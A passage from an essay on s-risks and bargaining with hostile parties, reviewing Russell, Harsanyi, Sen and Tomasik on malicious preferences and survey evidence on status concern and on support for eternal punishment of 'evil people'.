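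In *Human Compatible*, the computer scientist Stuart Russell (2019) takes up the same question, asking what a machine built to satisfy human preferences should do about nasty ones. He imagines a robot that maximises the combined satisfaction of two people, Alice and Bob. Alice's satisfaction is her own wellbeing plus a "caring factor" times Bob's, so a negative caring factor is the hostility weight α with its sign reversed. If Alice's factor is −2 and Bob is indifferent to her, each unit of wellbeing he gains adds 1 to his satisfaction and subtracts 2 from hers. The robot would then try to make Bob miserable even if Alice gained nothing else from it. Russell cites Harsanyi's exclusion and thinks it reasonable for designers to put "a (cautious) thumb on the scales".

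Russell is less confident about envy and pride, which he believes are much more common than sadism and have roughly the same mathematical effect. He repeats a story from the development economist Jeffrey Sachs, who met a farmer in Bangladesh after a flood. The farmer had lost his house, his fields, his animals and one of his children, but said he was pretty happy because his neighbour had lost his wife and all his children. Robbie could give such feelings little or no weight, but would have trouble detecting them, because an Alice who cares a lot about Bob and also envies him may behave just like an Alice who cares a little and feels no envy. Russell also worries that some pride may be essential to self-esteem, in which case ignoring it could do people real harm.

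All these proposals concern what someone in charge ought to do. Robbie's designers can leave Alice's malice out of the sum because, in the example, she can't stop them. But a party to a bargain can walk away. Because power shapes the terms, Tomasik concludes that even someone who gives every organism equal weight will have to accept a deal in which the strong get more. Suppose A has a hostility weight of 0.5 and so will not relieve its victims for less than 34. If B decides on principle to pay only the material cost of 1, A refuses and the victims go on suffering. Harsanyi's principle is more useful before anyone has that kind of power over the outcome, for instance when people are designing an AI system or writing a constitution.

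### Paying for hatred

If B does pay, an indifferent party gains by pretending to be hostile. B might guard against this by getting better at detecting lies, but the better B gets, the stronger a party's incentive to acquire the hatred it had been faking. Leaders could teach children, or train AI systems, to despise a neighbouring people, and this hatred would pass any test because it would be sincere.

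The usual way to separate compensation from extortion is to ask what the party would do if it knew nobody would ever pay. A compensated party would still cause the suffering, but an extortionist would not. Alice in Forethought's example is an extortionist, since she threatens animals because Bob cares about them. B cannot observe what would have happened without the prospect of payment, and compensation can lead to extortion. If a warlord tortures prisoners because he hates them and B buys their release, he and other warlords learn that prisoners are worth money. He may then capture people he has nothing against in order to sell their release.

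B could limit the damage by paying only for hostility that existed before anyone expected payment, much as governments that compensated slave owners paid for people who were already enslaved. Cultivating hatred after the cut-off date would then earn nothing. But B would find it hard to keep to that date, because if it cares about suffering, it will care as much about the next victims as about the first and be tempted to pay again. A hostile party that understands this has reason to ignore the cut-off. A firm refusal ever to pay would remove the incentive to cultivate hatred, but it would leave some victims to suffer whose tormentors would have stopped for money.

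Offering money may also fail with the most committed haters. Someone who regards punishing an enemy as a sacred duty may take the offer as an insult.

Payment is safest when the hostile party is likely to lose anyway, because a small payment is then enough, and small payments give others little reason to become hostile. Tomasik's example is Farmer Joe, who believes that African Americans deserve to be slaves and doesn't want anybody to change his mind. Joe's side has poor prospects in the long run, so Tomasik suggests that a couple of extra shirts might buy Joe's permission to try persuading him. The same holds in the bargaining model. If A expects to have only a 1% chance of keeping control of its victims, and otherwise to have their relief forced on it, the lowest payment it will accept falls from 34 to 0.34.

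The same reasoning can lead a growing party to delay a settlement. Tomasik compares a small political movement to a start-up whose founders must decide whether to sell now or wait for a better offer. His example is the movement to reduce wild animal suffering, which he thinks should not settle early for too little. A hateful movement that expected to grow would have the same reason to hold out.

### Containing the party that will not settle

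It takes little to satisfy Joe because the people who oppose slavery are already much stronger than he is. Parties facing a more powerful hater could try to gain the same advantage by forming a coalition. Its members would not have to feel strongly about the victims, as long as each preferred that their suffering be relieved and had only a small share of the enforcement burden.

But a coalition of the mildly concerned may be easy to break up. Parties who would help prevent some suffering in return for a modest concession might also tolerate it in return for one. Suppose a hostile party has a weight of 0.5 and the victims value their relief at 100, so the party counts that relief as a loss of 50. The party could outbid a campaigner who values the relief at 30 and win the support of everyone in between. The cheap-compromise argument therefore works only if a large group is willing to trade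 and the people who care about suffering can offer more than the people who want it.

Even a solid coalition may be unable to prevent suffering everywhere. Tomasik thinks a compromise with Joe would involve everyone being "99+% against slavery", because the opponents of slavery have nearly all the power. In most disputes, a remainder of less than 1% would be a very good result, but with an s-risk it may still be a catastrophe. If a future civilisation contained a million times as many minds as are alive today, a group that controlled 1% of its resources could torment ten thousand times today's population.

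Such a group might keep its share permanently. Technology may favour defence, letting a small territory hold out against a much larger attacker, as North Korea's nuclear weapons already help it do. AI systems that watch everyone could prevent a revolt. Outsiders may also decide that a war isn't worth fighting, or that interfering in another party's territory sets a bad precedent.

None of this matters much if the party's enemies are all outside its borders, because a group can't persecute a people from a galaxy that contains none of them. But it could create new victims, such as digital copies of the people it hates, and a border wouldn't prevent that. A settlement that gives each value system its own region of space would let people pursue unusual ideas of a good life, but it would also let a party that wants others to suffer torture them in private. The coalition would need a rule about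 what nobody may do to any sentient being anywhere, and a way to check that everyone follows it.

Tomasik is not optimistic about checking whether the parties comply. The Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes ours, is 110 million light years across, so messages between its edge and a congress at its centre would take 55 million years each way. The congress could send inspectors, but local rulers could destroy them and deny it. He thinks it might work better to put a balance of factions in every galaxy, so that they could restrain each other locally, and to agree on this arrangement before the first probes leave Earth. Even then, one faction might wipe out the rest in some galaxies, and AI systems might not keep the same goals for billions of years.

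Mixing the factions has a further drawback when one of them is hostile, because it puts that faction near the people it wants to hurt. Keeping it apart protects those people but leaves nobody nearby to see what it does to others. Mixing looks better if the hostile faction is weak everywhere and the local majority can be relied on to protect the people it targets. Separation looks better if the faction hates only certain existing people and has no interest in creating new people to hurt.

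### When everyone agrees to a violation of rights

A rule against inflicting extreme suffering would give every individual a right that no majority could override. The economist Amartya Sen showed in 1970 that even a modest set of individual rights can conflict with unanimous agreement when people have preferences about each other's lives. In his example, there is one copy of *Lady Chatterley's Lover*, which Prude, Lewd, or nobody will read. Prude would most like nobody to read it, but would rather read it himself than expose Lewd to it. Lewd would most like Prude to read it, and would rather read it himself than have nobody read it.

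1. Whether Prude reads the book or nobody does is Prude's business, and he prefers that nobody does.
2. Whether Lewd reads it or nobody does is Lewd's business, and he prefers to read it.
3. Both of them would rather have Prude read it than Lewd.

Nobody reading the book beats Prude reading it, Lewd reading it beats nobody reading it, and Prude reading it beats Lewd reading it. For each outcome, there is another that one of them has the right to insist on or that both prefer.

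Hostile preferences can produce the same circle with pain in place of the book. The two parties with hostility weights of 2 would both welcome a storm that cost each of them 10. Suppose each also has a shelter and the right to use it. If both stay outside, each comes out 10 ahead, and if both take shelter, each gets nothing, so both prefer that they both stay outside. But when both are outside, A has the right to go in, and would then get 20 instead of 10. That would leave B alone in the rain at −10, and B also has the right to go in, which would bring both of them back to zero.

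If the two could waive their rights by contract, each would agree to stay outside as long as the other did. Unbreakable contracts of the kind Forethought expects would then keep them both out in the storm. To prevent this, a settlement would have to make the right to shelter impossible to give up, which would forbid a deal that both parties want. Sen later suggested that people who respect one another's rights might not want all of their own preferences to count. The conflict would be resolved if people applied something like Harsanyi's exclusion to themselves in this way, but a party with a weight of 2 seems unlikely to do this voluntarily.

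Hatred that strong on both sides may be rare, and the victims of an s-risk are more likely to have no say. An agreement among the bargaining parties would then not be unanimous in Sen's sense, because the victims would object if anyone asked them. Their right would protect them from the bargaining parties. Dworkin (1981), in *Is There a Right to Pornography?*, distinguishes two ways of defending a freedom. A goal-based defence claims that restricting the freedom would make the community worse off in the long run, while a rights-based defence holds that the restriction would be wrong even if the community gained from it. If hostile wishes count, a goal-based rule against torture could in principle fail once enough people enjoyed the torture, whereas a rights-based rule would not depend on their numbers.

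### Offering something else instead

People who say they want an enemy to suffer may want several different things, some much less terrible than others.

| Substitute | Who might accept it | Who would refuse it |
|---|---|---|
| Exile | Someone who cannot bear to live alongside the enemy | Someone who minds the enemy doing well anywhere |
| Painless death | Someone who wants the enemy gone for good | Someone who thinks the enemy deserves pain |
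| Loss of rank | Someone who wants to stand above the enemy | Someone who resents the enemy's comfort |
| Apparent punishment | Someone who wants the experience of revenge | Someone who wants the punishment to be real |

A partial substitute can still lower the price of relief substantially. At a hostility weight of 0.5, a neutral benefactor would have to pay A at least 51 for relief worth 100 to the victims. If a substitute that cost nobody anything gave A 80% of the satisfaction A got from their suffering, the lowest price would fall to 11.

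Most substitutes leave somebody worse off. Loss of rank is probably the mildest, and it could satisfy a party whose concern was always status. Exile can destroy a community even if nobody is physically hurt. Painless death prevents suffering only by killing the people who would have suffered, which most moral views regard as a grave wrong. A coalition formed to protect the victims might well split over whether to offer it. A hostile party that would accept exile would have a reason to hide this and hold out for more.

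Staged punishment seems to offer the most satisfaction for the least suffering. A vengeful ruler could watch a convincing performance in which nobody was hurt. If he knows it is a performance and enjoys it anyway, as people enjoy violent films, everyone is better off. But some people will want real punishment, for much the same reason Daniel Dennett wanted real predators in his woods.

Deceiving them would not give them what they want either. In *Ethical Theory and Utilitarianism*, Hare argues that frustrating someone's desire is against his interest even if he never finds out. One of his examples is a dying man whose friends promise him that they will look after his children. If they break the promise, they have harmed him, although he is dead. On this view, a ruler who wanted his enemies to suffer and was secretly given a faked punishment has not received what he bargained for. Harsanyi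 could reply that a desire for others to suffer has no claim to satisfaction. But the ruler will ask for proof before he signs, and if anyone discovers a faked punishment, every other party has reason to doubt the promises made to it.

The performance must also be painless for the performers. Tomasik warns that even robot animals would probably suffer to some degree, because they would have to cope with the world. A simulated prisoner that had to answer any question the ruler asked and pass any test of whether its pain was real might need something very like pain.

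Offering a substitute for real suffering, such as an actor in a cell, does have one advantage over offering money. A party that only pretends to hate gets nothing from watching the actor, so the offer will not attract bluffers. It still rewards a party that has learned to hate genuinely.

The person hardest to satisfy is the one who sincerely believes that his enemies deserve to suffer. He considers exile too lenient, painless death an escape, and a performance of suffering a fraud. The best remaining offer may be a smaller amount of real suffering, such as a prison sentence with a fixed end and no torture. Someone who believes in proportionate punishment could accept that, but not someone who believes that his enemies deserve to suffer forever.

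## Surveys and pay data on status

Far more people care about their status than believe that anyone deserves to suffer forever. If caring about status gave them a stake in other people's misery, ordinary people as well as fanatics would be a problem for the cheap-compromise argument. Whether it gives them that stake depends on what they compare and whether they compare themselves with people above or below them.

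### Rank and distance

Suppose three people have wellbeing levels of 100, 60 and −1,000, and the third is in agony. Raising her to 0 would still leave her third, so anyone who cares only about rank would lose nothing.

Suppose instead that the man at 100 cares about his distance from the others, and subtracts half their average from his own score. At first that average is (60 − 1,000)/2 = −470, so his satisfaction is 100 + 235 = 335. Relief raises the victim to 0 and the average to 30, so his satisfaction falls to 85, although nothing in his own life has changed. If the woman at 60 makes the same comparison, she also loses 250. To get their consent, an outsider would have to pay each of them about 333 rather than 250, because each also minds the other's payment. The total is about 667, for relief worth 1,000 to the victim.

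A straight-line formula probably exaggerates the pleasure of being ahead over such large gaps. If that pleasure stops growing once the gap reaches 100, the man at the top gets all of it whether the victim is at −1,000 or at 0. We can't tell from salary data where the pleasure levels off, since no salary is as bad as a life of agony.

Alternatively, he may resent being behind but take no pleasure in being ahead. Then the relief leaves him no worse off, because no one is above him, and leaves the woman at 60 no worse off, because she is still 40 behind. Concern for status therefore makes people lose from the relief of extreme suffering only if they enjoy having others below them, and enjoy it more the further below those others are.

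### Choosing between two worlds

In 1995 Sara Solnick and David Hemenway gave hypothetical choices to 257 students, faculty and staff at the Harvard School of Public Health, and published the results in 1998. One choice was between a world where you earn $50,000 and others earn $25,000, and a world where you earn $100,000 and others earn $200,000, with the same prices in both. About half the respondents preferred the lower income that put them ahead of others, which economists call the positional answer. Harvard Magazine put the pooled figure for income at 48%.

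Solnick and Hemenway (2005), in *Are Positional Concerns Stronger in Some Domains than in Others?*, covered a wider range of goods. For housing, respondents chose between seven rooms when others have ten and five rooms when others have three (the positional answer). On the $50,000 income question, 33% gave the positional answer. When the amounts were four times as large, with a choice between $200,000 and $400,000, 48% did. For job interview clothes, 62% did.

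These answers imply a minimum strength of feeling. Someone who subtracts *k* times other people's income from her own prefers the $50,000 world if

50 − 25*k* > 100 − 200*k*,

which means *k* is above 2/7, or about 0.29. Multiplying every sum by four leaves that threshold where it was, so a fixed *k* can't explain why more people gave the positional answer at higher incomes. Perhaps some respondents felt that $50,000 was too little to live on comfortably and $200,000 was plenty.

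Most surveys of this kind have used small or convenience samples. In *Revisiting Positional Choice*, Behringer, Endres and van Treeck (2024) put similar questions to 1,552 people in Germany in December 2022 and allowed them to say that they had no preference. The income question offered €3,000 a month when others get €2,000, or €4,000 when others get €6,000. The first option is the positional answer, and 32.8% chose it, which here requires a *k* above 0.25. The positional share was 25.3% for leisure and 16.4% for debt. A child's IQ was the only item for which more people gave the positional answer than the other one.

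Behringer and colleagues also measured how much people compare themselves with others by averaging each person's responses to three statements, such as "I am not the type of person who compares often with others". On every item except debt, people who compare more were more likely to put position first. Controlling for satisfaction with income, attitudes to hard work and worries about economic growth made little difference, except that the link for leisure lost statistical significance.

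So a substantial minority do seem to care about position for its own sake. But we can't tell from these questions whether they like being ahead or hate being behind, because every respondent is ahead of the others in one world and behind them in the other. A question about relief would keep the respondent ahead in both. For example, we could ask someone who gets €3,000 whether she would mind others getting €2,500 instead of €1,000.

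Some also doubt that the answers mean what they appear to mean. *Is relative income of overriding importance for individuals?* argues that responses depend on how the survey is built and how much respondents know, and that people's actual choices show that they are interested in real income. A respondent who forgets the instruction about prices may choose the $50,000 world for material reasons, because she thinks that if everyone else earned twice as much as she did, they would outbid her for a house.

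### Pain is not much of a status good

According to Harvard Magazine, Solnick and Hemenway wondered whether it is ever possible to help someone without hurting others. Their example was cosmetic surgery, which raises the standard for everyone who hasn't had it. Their results suggest that relief from agony doesn't hurt bystanders in this way. If it did, bystanders would have good reason to object.

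The economist Robin Hanson had complained that Robert Frank wanted to tax some kinds of status-seeking and subsidise other activities without evidence about which to tax and which to subsidise. Hanson later collected several of the findings in a blog post, *Mea Culpa*. In the 1998 survey, attractiveness and intelligence were among the most positional items and holiday time was the least. In the 2005 survey, health and safety were among the least positional. A Swedish study from 2007 found that people cared a lot about how their income and cars compared with others', but not about how their leisure or the safety of their cars did.

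Respondents were also less positional about bads than about goods. The bads in the 2005 survey included unpleasant dental procedures and potholes. In the German survey, the least positional item was debt. Grolleau and Saïd (2008), in *Do You Prefer Having More or More than Others?*, repeated the American questions in France, including the comparison between goods and bads, and got mostly consistent results.

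This is the closest the surveys come to suffering, and it is encouraging, but it only puts an upper limit on how much people care about their relative position. Suppose a patient would rather have one painful dental procedure a year while others have none than have two while others have four. Her choice shows that she values each procedure another person has at less than a quarter of avoiding one herself. She might still be slightly pleased that another person needs a procedure if it doesn't affect her own treatment.

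*Keeping up with the Joneses*, a survey about health, found that most participants considered other people's situation but wanted everyone to have the same health. They were more positional when the question concerned physical appearance. People who want equal health would welcome relief for someone in agony, at least if they count her among those who should have it.

Individual answers about income may understate how much the parties to a bargain over the distant future would care about position. Those parties would be groups choosing on behalf of their descendants. Respondents in 1998 were more positional when they chose for their children than for themselves, and respondents in 2005 were more positional about public goods than private ones. The questions about public goods compared the respondent's community or country with others.

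### Who minds other people's pay

In hypothetical choices, people predict what they would mind. Surveys can instead measure how satisfied they are when the people around them actually earn more. Luttmer (2004), in *Neighbors as Negatives*, matched Americans' survey answers to average earnings in their local area, which typically had about 150,000 residents. The survey interviewed the same households again after several years. Among people with the same income, those with richer neighbours were less happy. A rise in neighbours' earnings reduced happiness about as much as a similar fall in one's own income.

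Taken literally, this puts *k* near 1, the level at which making everyone richer leaves the group no more satisfied in total. But Luttmer measured the effect of a whole area's earnings. Divided among 150,000 people, that effect implies almost no ill will towards any one of them, and nobody would notice the relief of a single neighbour. Relieving a large part of the population would have a larger effect, if people do respond to the average.

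It isn't clear that richer neighbours make people less happy. Ifcher, Zarghamee and Graham (2017), in *Local neighbors as positives, regional neighbors as negatives*, found that people tend to be happier when those living close by are richer, but less happy when people across the wider region are. A prosperous street may have better parks and less crime. Other people's success can also be a sign that you will soon do better yourself, much as drivers stuck in a tunnel cheer up when the next lane starts to move. Estimates like Luttmer's combine these benefits with any envy, so envy could be stronger than the overall effect suggests.

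Brady, Curran and Carpiano (2023), in *A test of the predictive validity of relative versus absolute income*, followed Americans over time and found that relative income predicted life satisfaction, psychological distress and two measures of health much better than absolute income did. This may be partly because people compete for the same opportunities, whatever they feel about each other. For example, if employers raise their requirements whenever more people have degrees, a family has to keep up with others just to get the same job. Relieving someone's agony would not set that family back unless that person then competed with them for the job.

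Neighbours' average income rises by the same amount whether a poor neighbour or a rich one gets a given raise, so it can't show whether people gain from having others below them. *Effect of Health Comparisons on Functional Health and Depressive Symptoms* summarises the economist James Duesenberry's 1949 suggestion that people whose income is below that of their reference group lose satisfaction, while those above it gain none. The paper adds that few studies had tested this.

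*Inequality at Work* (2012), by David Card and three other economists, is a good test of how employees react to learning what their colleagues earn. After a newspaper put the salaries of California state employees online, the economists told a random selection of University of California staff about the website. A few days later they surveyed those staff and others they hadn't told. Among employees who earned less than the median for their department and occupation, those told about the site were less satisfied with their pay and their jobs, and more of them planned to look for new work. Among employees above the median, those told were no happier than those who weren't. An employee's place in the ranking also mattered more than the size of the pay gap.

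Both results support relieving the victim at −1,000. If people suffer from ranking low but gain nothing from ranking high, her relief leaves the other two no worse off. The same is true if they respond to rank more than distance, because she is still last. However, the evidence comes from one employer and a single piece of news about colleagues' pay. Someone who learns that he earns more than a colleague may feel both pleasure and embarrassment, and report no change.

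In 2001 Norway's tax records became easy to search online, so anyone could look up the income of a neighbour, a cousin or a boss. In *The Effects of Income Transparency on Well-Being* (2020), Ricardo Perez-Truglia used surveys from 1985 to 2013 to compare the well-being of richer and poorer Norwegians before and after the change. The gap in happiness between them grew by 29% and the gap in life satisfaction by 21%.

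A widening gap could mean that the poor became less happy, that the rich became happier, or both. If the rich did gain, Norway would be evidence that people enjoy being richer than others as well as dislike being poorer. But the rich would have gained from learning their rank or from knowing that others could see it, and they could go on enjoying that after the poorest Norwegians became less poor, as long as the order stayed the same.

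In the European Social Survey, people who compared their incomes with someone else's most often named colleagues, and they tended to compare themselves with the people they met most. People may compare themselves so rarely with farm animals or digital minds that ordinary concern for status gives nobody a reason to keep them miserable. This could change for digital minds if people came to work with them as colleagues.

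### Being second from the bottom

Someone with no interest in other people's agony may still want to avoid coming last. In one of several experiments that Ilyana Kuziemko and three co-authors reported in *"Last-Place Aversion"* (2014), six players received different sums, from $1 to $6, and could see the ranking. Each then received another $2 to give to either the person one place above or the person one place below.

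For the player with $2, giving to the player below meant raising that person from $1 to $3 and falling to last place. Giving to the player above left the order as it was. Most players gave to the poorer person, but those in second-to-last place were the most likely to give to the richer one. Kuziemko and her colleagues found a similar pattern in survey data, where workers who earned just above the minimum wage were the most likely to oppose raising it.

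The laboratory result is easier to interpret than the survey. A worker just above the minimum wage might oppose an increase because he expects his employer to cut hours, or because he resents losing a small premium he worked for, and neither reason applies in the experiment. But people may be reluctant to let someone overtake for reasons other than a dislike of last place. Wenwen Xie and three colleagues (2017), in *Rank reversal aversion inhibits redistribution across societies*, asked people to decide whether to move money between two others. They were less willing when the transfer would make the poorer person the richer one. The people deciding had no place of their own to protect, so part of what looks like fear of last place may be respect for an existing order.

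On either explanation, people object to being overtaken. Raising the victim from −1,000 to 0 would not put her ahead of anyone, but raising her to 70 would put her ahead of the woman at 60, who might then object on both grounds. A human group with little prestige might therefore support a ban on torturing digital minds but oppose giving them property or votes. Someone trying to prevent extreme suffering could accept that outcome, whereas someone who wanted equal standing for the victims would have to overcome the group's opposition.

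Later experiments give more direct evidence about how people treat those at the bottom. In *Distributional Preferences in Larger Groups*, Fisman, Kuziemko and Vannutelli had people recruited online choose between two lists of seven or more incomes. A typical list ran from $10,934 to $188,371. In most versions the respondent's own income was the same on both lists, so respondents could choose the list on which others did worse without losing any money themselves. This is close to the question that the two-worlds surveys leave out.

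Respondents preferred lists in which the poorest person had more. The same respondents also tended to choose lists that lowered the income of the richest person and, in most sessions, of the person immediately above themselves. This combination fits Fehr and Schmidt's model, in which people feel goodwill towards those behind them, better than it fits the man who subtracts half of everybody's average.

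The choices were hypothetical, and people can easily be generous with imaginary money. The findings also concern income, which is a poor proxy for agony. *Individual utilities of life satisfaction reveal inequality aversion unrelated to political alignment* (2025) reports that people also dislike inequality in life satisfaction, and finds no link between this dislike and their politics. But one of its sample questions asks respondents to compare a sure 8 out of 10 with a medical treatment that would leave them at either 10 or 6, and a person at 6 still has a fairly good life.

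### Status when everyone is rich

All this evidence comes from people who still have bills to pay. The economist Fred Hirsch argued in *Social Limits to Growth* (1976) that concern for position becomes more important as material scarcity recedes. Once most people have enough food, clothing and transport, they spend more of what is left on things that growth can't make more plentiful, such as a house with an unspoilt view or a degree that few others have. If everyone spends more on competing for these things, nobody is any more likely to get them.

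In *Priority and Position*, the philosopher Christopher Freiman discusses Harry Brighouse and Adam Swift's strict definition of positional goods. The value of such a good depends on the owner's place in its distribution, so those with less can get a larger share only if those with more get a smaller one. Economic growth can't create more first places in a race, for example. David Althaus, who writes about s-risks, has applied a version of Hirsch's argument to the long-term future. In his version, if AI made material goods almost free, the parties to a bargain might care about little except their relative position.

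The survey evidence for this is mixed. The rise from 33% to 48% when the hypothetical incomes were four times larger is what Hirsch would predict. In Germany, people who were satisfied with their income were somewhat more likely to give the positional answer about income, though the link was significant only after controlling for several other attitudes. But in 2005 Solnick and Hemenway found that respondents' actual income had no significant effect. All the respondents were also far poorer than the citizens of a civilisation with galaxies to share out would be.

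If Hirsch is right, offers of material goods would be much less persuasive. A party with more planets than it can use won't give up anything it values for another planet, which weakens the fourth premise, that people who care about suffering have something worthwhile to offer. They could still offer prestige. A group that cared about suffering and very little about glory could let its rivals name the galaxies, take the seats of honour and claim credit for ending the suffering. The group would give up little it cared about, and its rivals might value the prestige, though only one of them could have the highest seat.

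The usual reply to Hirsch is that there need not be a single top position. Robert Nozick had already suggested in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974) that a society can limit differences in self-esteem if its members disagree about which achievements matter. The best chess player in a district and the best dahlia grower need not see each other as rivals.

In a single ranking, half the people are in the bottom half. If everyone takes part in five unrelated rankings, only one person in 32 is in the bottom half of all of them, and the other 31 could care most about a ranking that puts them in the top half. People can also change whom they live and work among. Nicolas Bottan and Perez-Truglia studied concern for relative consumption among medical students who were choosing where to train. This is a good setting because the same salary gives a doctor higher local standing in a poor city than in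 a rich one. A doctor who moves to the poorer city gains standing without making anybody there poorer.

Rankings in different fields can be related. Someone with enormous resources can hire a chess coach and a gardener to do better at both chess and flower shows, and winners in one field often want recognition from people in another. If two powerful parties both care about who controls more of the universe, success in other fields won't console the one that controls less.

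Still, chess and gardening don't require anyone to be in agony, and even a contest over galaxies requires only that someone lose. Suffering becomes useful for status when people gain rank by showing that they can do as they like with others. A ruler who is admired because nobody dares to protect his prisoners loses some of that admiration when they go free, even if they remain at the bottom of society.

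## Surveys on punishment and the suffering of enemies

People who believe that the wicked deserve to suffer want the suffering itself, whether or not it changes anyone's status. In *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism* (2026), David Althaus and his co-authors write that they at first found it extremely far-fetched that fanatics would use advanced AI to torment their enemies, perhaps forever. They became less sure of that after asking 3,082 adults in six countries what evil people deserve.

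### If hell did not exist

The countries were the United States, the United Kingdom, China, Turkey, Pakistan and Saudi Arabia. Althaus and colleagues based their results on the 1,084 respondents who met a set of quality criteria. Respondents rated three statements on a seven-point scale:

1. If there were no hell, or if it ceased to exist, people should create one "to punish all evil people with extreme suffering forever".
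2. The respondent would, if able, create "a system that makes deserving people feel unbearable pain forever".
3. The world should have a system like that.

A rating of 5 or more counted as agreement. Because many people gave inconsistent answers, the researchers concentrated on a group they call "consistent and concerning". People in this group agreed with a statement, said the most evil people should feel unbearable pain "Forever", and said at least 1% of the world's people deserve unbearable pain forever. The options for how long the pain should last ran from "Not at all" through minutes, hours and millions of years to "Forever".

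| Statement | US, UK and Pakistan | China, Saudi Arabia and Turkey |
|---|---|---|
| People should create hell | 11–14% | 19–25% |
| The world should have such a system | 8–11% | 19–24% |
| I would create such a system | 7–11% | 16–23% |

More than half of the 1,084 respondents said that at least 1% of humanity deserves unbearable pain forever, and a quarter said at least 7%. With a little over eight billion people alive, 1% is about 80 million and 7% is well over half a billion, far more than the number of dictators and serial killers.

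Respondents who wanted to create hell also tended to score higher on a sadism questionnaire, which the researchers chose because none of its items mention people deserving to suffer. The rank correlation was 0.25, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect match. Correlations with several signs of fanaticism ran from 0.26 to 0.37, and the strongest was with the view that society should always uphold the respondent's core principles, even if others disagree. These links are modest. Squaring 0.25 gives about 0.06, so sadism scores account for only about 6% of the variation in how respondents ranked on wanting hell. Most of those who want it are probably not sadists and would describe their view as a belief about justice.

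### Careless answers

These results exclude about two-thirds of the original respondents. Althaus and colleagues kept only people who passed two attention checks, reported answering with complete honesty and gave a plausible age. They also dropped anyone whose answers for the share of humanity that deserves eternal pain and the share that deserves an extremely happy life added up to more than 110%. The extra ten points allowed for arithmetic mistakes.

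That last rule could remove only respondents who condemned more than 10% of humanity, because nobody could say that more than 100% deserved a happy life. It may therefore make the remaining sample look more lenient than the population, although anyone who said that 80% of people deserve bliss and 60% deserve torment was probably not paying attention. When the researchers lowered the limit to 100%, the proportion condemning at least 1% of humanity fell from more than half to 45%. They also tried a much stricter sample of 748 people who were fluent in the survey's language and whose written comments showed that they had taken it seriously. The results were similar, though somewhat less retributive.

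Random clicking can't explain the main figures. A respondent who picks answers at random has a 3 in 7 chance of agreeing that people should create hell and a 1 in 11 chance of choosing "Forever" as the duration, and will almost certainly set the slider for the share of humanity at 1% or above. The chance of all three is about 4%, well below both 11% and 25%. A respondent who chose the far end of every scale would meet all three conditions, but would also have said that 100% of people deserve happiness and 100% deserve torment, so the rule about totals would have removed them.

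The answers to single statements are much less reliable. In the samples from China, Pakistan, Saudi Arabia and Turkey, between 51% and 57% agreed that people should create hell, compared with 18–20% in the American and British samples. But 43% of respondents clicking at random would also agree. On the other two statements, agreement in some of the four countries was below 43%.

Pakistan's sample was the worst. Only 13% of respondents met the inclusion criteria. Of those, 51% agreed that people should create hell, 25% agreed and also chose "Forever", and 10.5% did both and named a share of at least 1%. Not everyone who missed the 1% threshold was inconsistent. Someone who wants eternal torment for one person in a thousand holds a consistent view that would condemn about eight million people, but he isn't counted as consistent and concerning.

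Comparisons between countries deserve little weight. If the 1,084 respondents were spread evenly, each country would have about 180, and sampling error alone could move its figure by five or six points either way. The researchers also recruited the main American and British samples through the online platform Prolific, but used Positly in the other four countries. The two platforms can draw different respondents. On Prolific, 39% of Americans called themselves atheist or agnostic, compared with about 14% in a sample of Americans on Positly, which is much closer to the proportion in representative surveys.

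Professional translators worked on the questionnaire, but even a good translation can change what people are agreeing to. The usual Chinese word for hell, *diyu*, is also the name of the underworld in popular religion, where the dead are punished for a time before being reborn. The phrase "if hell didn't exist" describes the world as an atheist believes it to be, while a devout Muslim or Christian has to imagine that God arranged the world differently, and may agree simply to affirm that hell is just.

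### Wishing opponents dead

Political scientists have had a similar argument about partisan hatred in the United States. Nathan Kalmoe and Lilliana Mason asked Americans whether they ever thought the country would be better off if large numbers of the opposing party's supporters "just died". In surveys from 2017 and 2018, about one in five Democrats and one in six Republicans said they did. About 18% of Democrats and 14% of Republicans thought violence would be at least a little justified if the other party won the 2020 presidential election.

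Sean Westwood and three co-authors replied in 2022 with *Current research overstates American support for political violence*. They suspected that inattentive respondents were inflating the figures, and that respondents could take "violence" to mean anything from a shove to a murder. In four survey experiments with 4,904 people, they described specific acts of political violence and checked whether respondents had taken in what they read. Their median estimate of support for partisan violence was 2.9%, compared with a median of 18.5% in existing estimates. Even under generous assumptions about inattentive respondents, their maximum was below 7%. Almost all respondents wanted the police to charge the attackers.

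Kalmoe and Mason have stressed in response that support for violence is conditional. This seems fair, since a voter who condemns an unprovoked attack on a stranger might still approve of force after an election he believed was stolen. But conditional support may not reflect hostility, because a person who would fight over a stolen election may want only the rightful winner in office and not want anyone to be hurt.

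The question about deaths comes closer to measuring a wish for harm. But someone who thinks the country would be better off without millions of his opponents may be thinking about the next election. He hasn't said whether he wants them to suffer before dying, and he might be just as pleased if they all moved abroad.

Althaus and colleagues followed Westwood and his co-authors' advice to guard against inattentive answers, by screening out inattentive people and requiring several answers to agree, but not their advice to ask specific questions. "Evil people" is as vague as "violence", and Althaus and colleagues suspect that many respondents, reading fast to earn more per hour, treated the question as "Evil people: Yay or boo?" Fewer people would probably agree if the question were more specific, for example if it described one man, what he did and the first thousand years of his punishment.

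It is hard to guess how much the figures for creating hell should be reduced. If they shrank by the same factor of six as the estimates of partisan violence, they would be about 2% in the lower group of countries and 3–4% in the higher one. That correction is probably too large, because the researchers had already filtered the sample. But even 2% of the world's adults is more than a hundred million people.

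Westwood and his co-authors also found that inattention exaggerated the relationships between support for violence and other traits by a factor of about four. Careless respondents who tend to agree with everything will agree both that people should create hell and that their own group deserves more respect, which makes the two views look connected. So the link between fanaticism and wanting hell could be weaker than it appears.

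The number of fanatics in the world is uncertain too. Althaus and colleagues estimate that there are at least hundreds of millions, and cite Gallup polls from 2008 to 2010 that imply about 760 million adults thought that individuals or small groups were sometimes justified in killing civilians. Such questions are open to the objections that Westwood and his co-authors raised. They also measure what people would tolerate for a cause more than what they want for its own sake.

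### Deterrence or desert

Althaus and colleagues suggest that some people may want hell to exist because it would frighten people into behaving well, which could explain some of the inconsistent answers. This preference isn't hostile. Someone who held it would be satisfied with an empty hell that everybody believed in, and even more satisfied with a cheaper way of preventing crime.

The psychologist Kevin Carlsmith spent much of his career trying to separate retribution from deterrence as motives for punishment. In experiments he published with John Darley and Paul Robinson in 2002, people read about crimes and chose sentences for them. The researchers varied how blameworthy the offender was, which matters for retribution. They also varied how likely such crimes were to go undetected, which matters for deterrence, since a penalty that criminals seldom face has to be harsher to put them off.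 The sentences rose with blameworthiness but hardly changed with the chance of detection. Yet the same people approved of deterrence when asked about it as a policy.

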